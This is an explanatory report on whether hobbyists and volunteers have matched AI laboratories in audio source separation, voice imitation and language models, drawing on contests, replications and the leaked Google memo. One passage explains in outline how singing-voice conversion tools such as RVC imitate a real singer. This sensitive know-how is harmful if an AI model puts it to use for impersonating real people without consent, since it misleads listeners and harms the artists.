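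Blending works because models make different mistakes. If two models' errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging their outputs halves the energy of the error, a gain of 3 decibels. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. *Sound Demixing Challenge 2023 Music Demixing Track Technical Report* (Kim, Lee and Jung, 2023), from the Korea University group, reports a score of 8.97 for a blend of five models and 8.51 for the best of the five alone, which was one of Meta's. One version of the group's own design took only three days to train on two RTX 3090s, the same gaming card that can run Alibaba's image generator.

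Fabbro and colleagues also asked seven professionals (singers, songwriters, producers, engineers and teachers) to compare short clips from the three highest-scoring teams. Over 583 comparisons, Jensen's system came first, ZFTurbo's second and ByteDance's third, the reverse of the order by SDR. The differences were so small that the organisers split the prize for this test three ways, and with only seven listeners the order could easily be chance. Still, ByteDance's lead of 0.7 decibels in SDR over ZFTurbo gave it no visible advantage with the people who would use the software, and two entries from outside the industry had matched it in listening quality.

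Volunteers kept going after the contest. ByteDance researchers published the design of a newer model, Mel-Band RoFormer, and Jensen trained it and made the first high-quality weights public. This is replication in Cottier's sense, at least loosely, and by an individual. On MVSEP's test of 100 one-minute songs, the scores for vocals run as follows:

| Model | Trained by | Vocal SDR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
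| Demucs 4 | Meta | 8.33 |
| UVR-MDX-NET Inst HQ 4 | Ultimate Vocal Remover volunteers | 9.71 |
| Mel-Band RoFormer | Kimberley Jensen | 11.01 |
| BS-RoFormer Leap, June 2026 | An individual known as unwa | 11.72 |
| BS-RoFormer 124 bands, July 2026 | MVSEP | 12.33 |

The figure for unwa's model comes from mickeyzo, in *Verification*, a discussion on the model's download page. Jensen's model leaves a little over half as much error energy as Meta's. MVSEP runs this test and ranks its own models in it, but *Beyond SDR* (2026), an outside check, found a similar gap. It tested free models on 50 songs and measured 8.63 decibels on vocals for Meta's model, 10.78 for BS-RoFormer and 10.87 for SCNet-XL. Volunteers and MVSEP contributed much to the public weights of the latter two, which are newer designs. On bass, BS-RoFormer was no better than Meta's model.

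There is much less evidence comparing volunteers' models with commercial products. An entry for Fadr, a commercial service, ranks 235th on MVSEP's *Quality Checker*, scoring 10.13 decibels for vocals on an artificial test that pairs unrelated voices and backing tracks. Meta's free model scored 10.23 on the same test, and by July 2025 the top entry on MVSEP's *Synth leaderboard* had reached 14.58. But Fadr's entry number is lower than those of entries from April 2024, so the tested version is probably several years old. AudioShake claims 13.5 decibels for its latest vocal model, higher than anything in the table above, but on a different, public set of songs. Meta's *SAM Audio* (2025) compared a new model with AudioShake, Moises, LALAL.AI and Fadr on separating instruments, and included free models from companies but none trained by volunteers. A fair comparison would run the newest volunteer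 models and the newest products on one set of secret songs, as the 2023 contest did.

Even then, SDR would not settle the matter. Volunteers now train some models to keep more of the sound's "fullness" even if a little of the other parts leaks in, which lowers the score. One of unwa's models for extracting backing tracks scores 1 decibel below Jensen's and is noisier, but MVSEP offers it for users who want the fullest sound.

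### Singing in someone else's voice

In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that sounded like a duet between Drake and The Weeknd, though neither had taken part. It drew millions of plays before streaming services removed it under pressure from Universal Music Group, the artists' label. Ghostwriter did not publish the method, but commentators linked the song to the free *singing-voice conversion* programs, especially so-vits-svc, that hobbyists were then using for such imitations.

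A person sings the song, and these programs change the voice to that of another singer, the target. One network converts the singing into a description of the sounds, discarding most of what identifies the original singer. A separate step tracks the melody. A synthesiser trained on recordings of the target then rebuilds the performance from both. A later program, RVC, also replaces part of the description with the closest matches from the target's recordings, so that less of the original singer's voice remains. Its developers recommend at least ten minutes of clean audio of the target. A pop star's voice is usually mixed with a backing track, so RVC comes with Ultimate Vocal Remover's models to extract it. The volunteers' work on demixing thus made voice imitation easier.

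The developers of so-vits-svc wanted to make anime characters sing, and they asked users not to use the program on real people. They could not enforce this once anyone could download it. The program was built on published research, including a speech network from Facebook.

The popularity of "Heart on My Sleeve" is poor evidence of the software's quality, because many listeners came to hear a known imitation, and because Ghostwriter wrote and performed the song. The nearest formal test is the academic Singing Voice Conversion Challenge of 2023, in which a large online panel rated 26 entries, including two baselines. The best entry sounded as natural as a human singer, but none resembled its target as closely as the target's own recordings did. These scores are for research entries, so they don't show how the hobbyists' programs compared.

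## Did hobbyists ever match the laboratories at text?

Hobbyists roughly matched the laboratories at text once, in 2019, with a copy of a model that the laboratories were already leaving behind. Language models soon cost far more to train than the small speech and song-splitting models that individuals could build. Volunteers came close to matching OpenAI's GPT-3 in early 2022. Hobbyists had mostly not caught up with ChatGPT in 2023, though many people believed they had. Since then, individuals have mattered mainly by developing methods and software that laboratories adopted.

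### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It released only the smallest at first, because it feared that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate someone by email or automate abuse on social media. The next two sizes followed in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a staged release, which left time to study the risks at each step.

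In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of the full-size GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never worked with this kind of model. Google lent him a more powerful machine than OpenAI had used, free of charge, through a programme for researchers. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

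His copy turned out to be poor. The usual measure for such a model is its *perplexity* on text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* words. (Models work with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words.) A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 on three standard tests. Leahy's copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, according to Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), and he doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. Hardware alone was not enough to match GPT-2. Leahy blamed differences in his training settings, some of which he had to guess because OpenAI had not published its own.

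Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did better. In late August, just after OpenAI released the third size of GPT-2, they and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, with the weights of a copy that had 1.5 billion parameters. They had no experience with language models either, and Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. But they started from the code for Grover, a similar model from academics in Seattle, and kept nearly all its settings, which is probably how they avoided Leahy's trouble. They also had to rebuild the training text, which OpenAI had not released. They gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, then removed near-duplicates, very short pages and Wikipedia, which several tests draw on. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

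Two students matched the full GPT-2 six months after its announcement, and people could download their copy about two and a half months before OpenAI's. They were still behind the frontier, since Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters by August. By then OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The students stood out because they were willing to publish a model of the full size, which none of the others had done.

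It is hard to say how much they influenced OpenAI, which had already planned to release the full model within a few months. When it did so in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous, smaller version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). It also conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. According to MIT Technology Review, Cohen went further and argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. That argument is reasonable for a model that cost $50,000 to copy, but it is weaker for models that cost more.

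The students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model. Facebook used it to train RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and it was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Copying GPT-2 later became a hobby project. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that code by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. The copies may still be worse than the originals in some respects. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, gave his home-made models and OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 the same extra training in following instructions, then had another language model compare their answers.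 OpenAI's 2019 weights consistently won.

### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In July 2020 Leahy founded EleutherAI with Leo Gao and Sid Black to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Google's free programme had been enough for GPT-2 but was too small for this project. CoreWeave, the cloud-computing company that later supported VQGAN-CLIP, was just starting out and wanted to test its equipment, so it offered to provide the chips. It asked for public thanks and a model that anyone could use, and EleutherAI reported that no money would change hands.

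Progress was slow. EleutherAI later described a global chip shortage, members fitting the work around their day jobs, and a training run that crashed more than once because everyone had forgotten to clear the storage. The group published models of 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Black, Biderman and colleagues trained it on 96 A100 chips and wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that they believed it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could freely download.

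The Cottier case studies count EleutherAI's model as a failed replication of GPT-3, and by the strict definition it was one. But The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* reported that it came close to the largest GPT-3 on benchmarks, and there is reason to believe this. A month after the model's release, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a more efficient recipe for training language models that uses smaller models and much more text. Cottier calculated that this recipe would match GPT-3 with a third of the computing, and he estimated that EleutherAI used only slightly less than that. EleutherAI had found something like the recipe by accident. It had planned to stop after one pass through its training text but continued because the model kept improving.

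There are still reasons to be cautious about the benchmark results. Black and colleagues could afford to test OpenAI's models only without worked examples in the prompt, although they also tested their own with five. Small scoring choices also make a large difference. On one multiple-choice test, EleutherAI found that grading the text of the answer instead of its letter raised scores by about as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. By early 2022, OpenAI had also made the GPT-3 that its customers used much better than the 2020 version.

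Meta's OPT-175B followed three months later. Cottier counted it as the first successful replication of GPT-3, which gave him his figure of 23 months. When a reader objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3 despite similar benchmark scores, Cottier replied that if he were starting again he would probably not class it as a success. He thought GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, was probably better than GPT-3, and counting that model instead would make the lag 27 months. A stricter judge might wait for LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Whichever of the three models is counted as the first replication, a company with millions of dollars was behind it.

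Money explains most of this. Cottier's figures of $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B cover only the final training run. Including experiments and failed attempts, Rethink Priorities puts the computing at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. In a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as wages, though that estimate is very uncertain (3 to 81 times). Ideas and training text posed little difficulty, since most of the ideas were public and text was cheap. Expertise was a serious obstacle, especially for small groups, because those with less money for computing needed more of it. Cottier estimated that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 with $10 million for computing, because they could afford mistakes. With $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and equipment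 to do it.

EleutherAI could not keep its people, either. Leahy left to start a company, Conjecture, and others went to OpenAI and Stability AI. The group's explanation is that it was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. It reorganised as a non-profit research institute. By the end of 2022, others had released larger open models, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth in size. The group had stopped training big models partly because it couldn't go on and partly because it no longer felt that researchers needed it to supply models to study.

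### The leaked weights and the Google memo, 2023

Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with researchers who applied for them, but somebody leaked them within about a week, in early March 2023. Amateurs now had a base model they could not have trained themselves, and they adapted it quickly. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, got it running at a usable speed on a MacBook by storing each parameter in only four bits. Eric Wang fine-tuned it with LoRA in a few hours on one gaming graphics card. University groups built chatbots on it, including Alpaca from Stanford, Vicuna from several universities and Koala from Berkeley. Vicuna and Koala each cost a few hundred dollars or less to train.

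On 4 May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, with a note that the editors disagreed with it (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*). A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The researcher wrote that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google found hard to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The larger figures presumably refer to PaLM, a Google model of that size.

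The argument for this rested on LoRA. A LoRA add-on cost about $100 to make and was small enough to share, and people could combine several, adding instruction-following first and then dialogue or tool use. A company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost all such improvements. The author concluded that thousands of people making cheap improvements every day would overtake a few teams making expensive ones, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. The author expected open models to surpass Google's and OpenAI's eventually unless the companies changed course, and wanted Google to publish some small models of its own.

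The $10 million in the memo paid for a whole model, while the $100 paid for fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had already paid to train. The memo's timeline begins with Meta's launch of LLaMA, so its author plainly knew this, but believed that good base models would keep being released.

The evidence of quality was weaker than the evidence of speed. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the memo's central chart, which came from Vicuna's developers. They had GPT-4 grade each model's answers relative to ChatGPT's, which were set at 100%. Plain LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92%, and Google's own chatbot, Bard, 93%. The memo's author called this method suspect and also relied on two tests with human judges. In Koala's test, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. In a test by Open Assistant, a volunteer project, the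 open model won 48.3% of comparisons.

### What the imitators had copied

Most of the Koala team soon challenged this reading of their results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They and their co-authors, including Charlie Snell, who had written the history of the CLIP art scene, set out to measure what a model gains from being distilled from ChatGPT.

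Researchers fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of other people's ChatGPT conversations, collected from public websites. In a blind test, about 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new requests and judged about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised by how good its answers looked.

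On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the imitators were no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes worse. The scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, show the pattern:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

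ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, training on the most imitation data raised the share of cases in which LLaMA did the same from 13% to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The proportion of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitator gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but nearly everything in its answer was false. Crowd workers without expert knowledge rarely noticed such errors. GPT-4 showed much the same bias as a judge, which casts doubt on the Vicuna chart as well. The human test also left out programming requests, because crowd workers couldn't assess them, so it missed one of the areas where the gap was widest.

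Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to how fine-tuning works. A model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which uses perhaps a thousand times more text than the imitation models were fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express that knowledge in a useful form. If the examples contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to guess confidently instead. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

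The study was limited by its simple methods of collecting data, and the researchers could not rule out that ChatGPT had seen some of the test questions in training. The study's title is also too sweeping, given later results. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. This imitation probably succeeded where earlier ones had failed because Alibaba had already trained its model on a great deal of mathematics, so the thousand examples drew out an ability that was largely there. That fits the Berkeley explanation.

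### The memo as a forecast

The memo's central prediction is hard to judge because it had no date and applied only if the companies did not change their approach. Three and a half years later, the main claim looks wrong. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. People do pay for restricted models. OpenAI's revenue had passed $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. But the author predicted that people would refuse to pay only if free models were about as good, and for the most demanding work they have not been.

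The memo's argument about small improvements fared worse, because stacks of cheap add-ons didn't overtake the large models. The open-weight models that came closest to the frontier were new base models, which well-funded companies trained from scratch. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, estimated in late 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Gudibande and colleagues had said in 2023 that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating ChatGPT, and their advice held up better than the memo's argument. According to the memo, Meta was also the one clear winner, because so many volunteers were improving its design for free, but Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models.

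The memo was much more accurate about access. Ordinary people can run capable models on their own computers, fine-tune them in an evening, and find ones without restrictions. Google began publishing small open-weight models under the name Gemma in February 2024, in line with the memo's advice, whether or not the memo was the reason. OpenAI published open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2. For forecasters, the memo is mainly a warning about extrapolating from six weeks of rapid progress. Most of the improvement in those weeks came from drawing out the abilities of a model that a company had just paid to train, which could happen only once per base model.

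### Methods and software by individuals, 2023 to 2026

Individuals have had more success in improving parts of the process than in producing whole models. One example began on Reddit in June 2023. LLaMA could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages of text. It kept track of word order with *rotary embeddings*, which EleutherAI had also used in GPT-NeoX-20B. The model represents each token partly as *d*/2 pairs of numbers and rotates pair *i* of the token at position *m* through an angle of

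*m* · *b*^(−2*i*/*d*), with *b* = 10,000

Some pairs turn quickly and record small differences in position, while others turn slowly and record large ones. Beyond position 2,048, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

A hobbyist called kaiokendev found that dividing every position by four, with some fine-tuning, let LLaMA handle about 8,000 tokens. Researchers at Meta published the same idea at almost the same time and acknowledged the hobbyist's work. But this method slows every pair by the same factor, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. Another Reddit user, bloc97, proposed changing the base instead, from *b* to *b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2)), where *s* is how many times longer the text should be. The fastest pair (*i* = 0) then turns as before, the slowest turns *s* times more slowly, and the rest fall in between.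 This worked without fine-tuning. Bloc97, whose name is Bowen Peng, then developed a better version called YaRN with three others, one of them from EleutherAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba adopted YaRN, and OpenAI used it in the open-weight models it released in 2025.

The Muon optimiser came out of a contest. Keller Jordan, a researcher then outside the big laboratories, had turned Karpathy's GPT-2 code into a public race to train a small model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight chips. The starting time was 45 minutes. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns each measurement of the model's errors into a change in its parameters. Jordan noticed that the standard rule's changes, when arranged as a matrix, were strong in a few directions and almost nil in the others. Muon evens them out. Any matrix can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ lists the strength of the change in each direction, and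 Muon replaces it with approximately *U**V*ᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon shrinks the matrix and repeats a step such as

*X* ← ½ (3*X* − *X* *X*ᵀ *X*)

which pushes each strength towards 1 without calculating it. Related ideas had existed in academic work, and Jordan's co-authors included academics and a founder of a cloud-computing company.

In their tests, Muon trained a model to the level of the full-size GPT-2 in 10 hours on eight H100 chips, against 13.3 hours with the standard optimiser. At ordinary rental prices, the 10-hour run costs a few hundred dollars, while a model of that level would have cost Gokaslan and Cohen about $50,000. It was doubtful whether Muon would work on very large models until Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried it in early 2025 and found that it needed only about half as much computing as the standard optimiser. Moonshot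 later used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5. OpenAI hired Jordan soon after he published the method.

Individuals have also written influential *harnesses*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program now called OpenClaw in November 2025. It connects a language model to the user's messaging apps, files and calendar so that the model can carry out errands unprompted. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger too. He had already built a successful software company, so he was an amateur only in the sense that he started this project alone and without a professional budget. OpenClaw's popularity shows that one person saw what users wanted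 before the laboratories offered it. It is weak evidence that amateurs can match the laboratories in ability, because the intelligence comes from whichever model the user connects, often Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Security researchers soon found malicious add-ons in its public library, which are a risk when a program can read someone's email.

Hobbyists also use the laboratories' models directly to do work that was once beyond them. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that they were rebuilding the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot pointed out that the job suits AI agents because software can automatically compare the rebuilt game with the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match. That month, the operators of decomp.dev, a site for these projects, announced that they were closing it because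 AI had broken the community side of the hobby. Here amateurs have gained a skilled professional's ability in one narrow field, but where they use a closed model, its developer could withdraw that ability at any time.

### Which kinds of "outperform" apply to text

In blind comparisons, people liked the open chatbots of 2023 roughly as much as ChatGPT, but Gudibande and colleagues showed that this was weak evidence that the chatbots' answers were as accurate. Preference is a sensible standard for a voice or a picture, since pleasing people is much of the point, but people can prefer a written answer for its style even when it is wrong.

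In mid-2024 an amateur, David Noel Ng, took first place on Hugging Face's well-known leaderboard for text models. He made his model by repeating seven of the middle layers of an existing open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, using two gaming cards and no further training. But the leaderboard ranked only open-weight models, on public tests, and Alibaba had trained the model he started from. The best benchmark result by a small unfunded group against a closed model is still the Brown students' match with GPT-2, and by then Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2.

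Hobbyist text models most clearly meet the standard on cost, provided that someone else has paid for the base model. Results on narrow tasks are mixed. Even the imitator that Gudibande and colleagues trained specifically for Natural Questions scored 27 to ChatGPT's 31. But Muon and YaRN were better than the methods several laboratories had been using, and those laboratories switched to them. Adopting better methods speeds up the leaders as well as the followers, so it does not necessarily shorten the lag.

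## Why did small groups win where they did?

The most important reason small groups won was that somebody else had already paid for a base model, or that the task was small enough not to need one. Cheap fine-tuning, many attempts, quick feedback, narrow goals and freedom from professional constraints explain much of the rest. Forecasters should expect similar cases only where these conditions recur.

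### Work that others had paid for

Almost every small group started from something that a company or a university had made.

| Case | What others supplied | What the small group trained |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP, 2021 | Both models | Nothing |
| Stable Diffusion variants, from 2022 | The base model | Add-ons and fine-tuned versions |
| LLaMA chatbots, 2023 | The base model, through a leak | Add-ons and fine-tuned versions |
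| Skywalker face swap, 2020 | The finished shot and free software | Probably a model of one actor's face |
| OpenGPT-2, 2019 | Google's computing and academics' code | A whole model |
| Kokoro, 2024 | A published design, some computing and synthetic speech | A whole model |
| Jensen's vocal separator, after 2023 | ByteDance's published design | A whole model |

The first three depended entirely on a professional release or a leak, and work began almost as soon as the models were available. The day after OpenAI published CLIP, hobbyists were combining it with image generators. According to the Google memo that Patel and Ahmad published, a programmer released code for fine-tuning LLaMA on a single gaming card ten days after the model leaked.

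The last three trained whole but small models. The computing for Kokoro's first version cost $400, and the copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000. EleutherAI's volunteers fell short at the size of GPT-3, where the final training run alone cost millions. Muon is the clearest exception to the pattern because it is a training method, which can be tested on a small model and then used on a large one.

Two of the three rankings in the 2023 demixing contest came close to testing whether small groups need someone else's pretrained model. Fabbro and colleagues banned pretrained models and gave every team the same 203 songs, in which they had deliberately mislabelled some instruments or let the sound of one leak into another. Three entrants from the Central Conservatory of Music in Beijing won the ranking for mislabelled songs with 7.46 decibels, against 4.84 for the organisers' best baseline. On the songs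 with leakage, the Korea University group scored 6.58 and ZFTurbo 6.38, against a baseline of 5.33. ByteDance was not in the top five of either ranking, though it may not have tried.

Small groups can do well from scratch when the models are small and everybody has the same data. Companies usually have more data, and it helps. In the 2021 contest, Défossez's model scored 7.32 decibels when he trained it only on the public songs and almost 1 decibel more with extra ones. The 2023 collection was also small enough for some entrants to find the mislabelled tracks by ear, which the organisers said would be impractical with a large one.

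### What LoRA makes cheap

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large *matrices*, grids of numbers that transform the data passing through the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number. In LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed at Microsoft, the original matrix *W* stays fixed and training produces only a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added, but it can contain only *r* independent patterns of change. The user chooses *r*, the *rank*, and usually makes it small. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. (Most versions also multiply *BA* by a constant that sets its strength.)

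A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses, *B* and *A* have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each. Together they make an add-on of 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, which reduced the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of GPT-3, instead of 35,000.

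Each training step still runs the whole model, so training 256 times fewer numbers does not reduce the computation 256-fold. Hu and colleagues measured a rise in training speed on GPT-3 from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, which saves about a quarter of the time. The memory needed fell more, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. For hobbyists, the saving in memory probably matters most, because it lets them fine-tune on a graphics card they already own. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making an image add-on can take as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount on an RTX 3090.

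An add-on can learn only so much. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when there was more to learn than the add-on could hold. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and learned only whether each answer was right. That is at most about 320,000 bits of information, and even a rank-1 add-on for this model has 3 million numbers. Continued training on large amounts of new text is much more demanding. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, in which add-ons of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning both in continued training and in learning to follow instructions. At rank 256, the add-on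 caught up on instructions but not on continued training.

LoRA is good at drawing out and redirecting what a model already knows, but worse at giving it a large body of new knowledge. This helps explain why stacks of add-ons did not replace new base models. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT had a similar limit. LoRA explains much of the variety of image styles and some of the chatbots of 2023, but VQGAN-CLIP, Kokoro and OpenGPT-2 did not use it.

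### The best of a thousand attempts

When many people try something, the public mostly sees the best result. Suppose that the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of *n* independent attempts is then expected to lie above the average by

*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

standard deviations, where *φ* is the height of the curve at *x* and *Φ* is the share of attempts that fall below *x*.

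| Number of attempts | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Suppose a crowd's average is two standard deviations below a studio's. Each amateur has about a 2.3% chance of beating the studio's average. Among 1,000 amateurs, about 23 will beat that average, and the best should beat it by about 1.2 standard deviations. The crowd can produce the winner even though nearly all its members are worse than the studio, and usually no one counts the failures.

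The crowd's advantage is easily lost. If the studio makes six attempts and releases the best, it gains about 1.27 standard deviations and is level with the crowd again. If the crowd's average is four standard deviations below the studio's, the crowd needs roughly 20,000 attempts for its best one to match the studio's average.

Amateurs who start from the same base model share its weaknesses, so their attempts are not independent. If a fraction *ρ* of the variation in quality is common to all of them, the expected lead of the best over the average shrinks to *E*ₙ × √(1 − *ρ*). For 1,000 attempts, the lead is about 2.3 deviations when *ρ* is one half, still enough to overcome a two-deviation gap. When *ρ* is three quarters, it is about 1.6, and the studio wins. A published base model brings in many more participants but makes their results more alike. Hawkins and colleagues cite a count of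 more than 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These versions are probably much better at covering different subjects than at overcoming a weakness of the original.

The demixing contest suggests that the number of attempts mattered less than the calculation implies. In the second phase of the ranking that allowed any training data, ByteDance scored highest with 5 entries. ZFTurbo submitted 24 and Jensen 134, and the team with the most entries among the top five, 172, came fifth. Some of the benefit of many attempts is also luck. In 2021 the organisers scored every second-phase entry on the full set of secret songs, which encouraged teams to submit as many as possible in the hope that one would do well. In 2023 they limited this by making each team choose three entries, but people who watch a clip because it went viral don't correct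 for luck in this way.

### Feedback that is fast and correct

Amateurs did best where they could judge results quickly. The professionals in the demixing contest took an average of 28 seconds to compare two clips. VQGAN-CLIP took about three minutes to make a picture on a data-centre chip, so a user could make and judge more than a dozen in an hour. Jordan's contest gave entrants a fixed score to reach in under 45 minutes, and the hobbyists rebuilding video games can check every attempt with software. EleutherAI had a much harder time with GPT-NeoX-20B because mistakes in a long training run are expensive and may not show up until late.

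Fast feedback helps only if it measures the quality being improved. For example, a hobbyist who used crowd workers' quick votes to improve an imitation of ChatGPT would have made its answers more pleasing but no more accurate.

### Narrow goals and fewer constraints

Shamook had one face to improve, and many of the image add-ons depict a single character or style. The Google memo observed that the people making these models were immersed in their genre, and its author doubted that a company could understand it as well. Makers who are also users know what counts as good and don't have to please anyone else. Even in the demixing contest, the producers tended to prefer Jensen's system, while the musicians and the teacher tended to prefer ByteDance's, although with seven listeners this could be chance.

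Specialising often damages a model's other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained a model on 20 billion tokens of code and tested how much of its earlier ability remained. The model scored 0.545 after full fine-tuning and 0.617 with a rank-256 add-on. A company that sells a general assistant can't accept such a loss, but someone who wants only a coding tool may.

Individuals also take legal risks that companies avoid. The memo's author thought LLaMA's licence would barely restrain individuals, because they could claim personal use and prosecuting them was impractical. The author also thought the licence did not cover LoRA add-ons, because they circulated separately from Meta's weights. The makers of 15.ai and "Heart on My Sleeve" used famous voices in ways a large company would probably have had to license. But the removal of both the site and the song showed that this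 freedom lasted only while the makers attracted little attention or nobody enforced the rules.

Amateurs lead in some areas only because professionals choose not to compete. For example, hobbyists dominate the making of nonconsensual sexual images of real people, which large companies generally prohibit. Such a lead is poor evidence about who has the better technology, but it still matters to anyone concerned about misuse, because people who want to cause harm will not share the companies' scruples.

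### User innovation before AI

Researchers studied similar behaviour long before these tools existed. In *Free Innovation* (2017), Eric von Hippel of MIT describes tens of millions of people who develop things in their own time and give them away. The most useful evidence for comparing them with professionals comes from whitewater kayaking. *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency* (Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen, 2011) used specialist magazines and four experts to identify 108 important equipment innovations since 1955. Users developed 94 of them (87%) and manufacturers 14.

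Users as a group spent about $367 million over 55 years, against $84 million for manufacturers, but each innovating user spent only $2,000 to $4,100 a year. Including the cost of failed attempts, the researchers estimated that each important innovation cost users $3.9 million and manufacturers $6.1 million. After further adjusting for the two groups' different working circumstances, they concluded that users were about three times as efficient. They valued users' time at the minimum wage, which probably makes users look more efficient than they were, since many of the early innovators were engineers.

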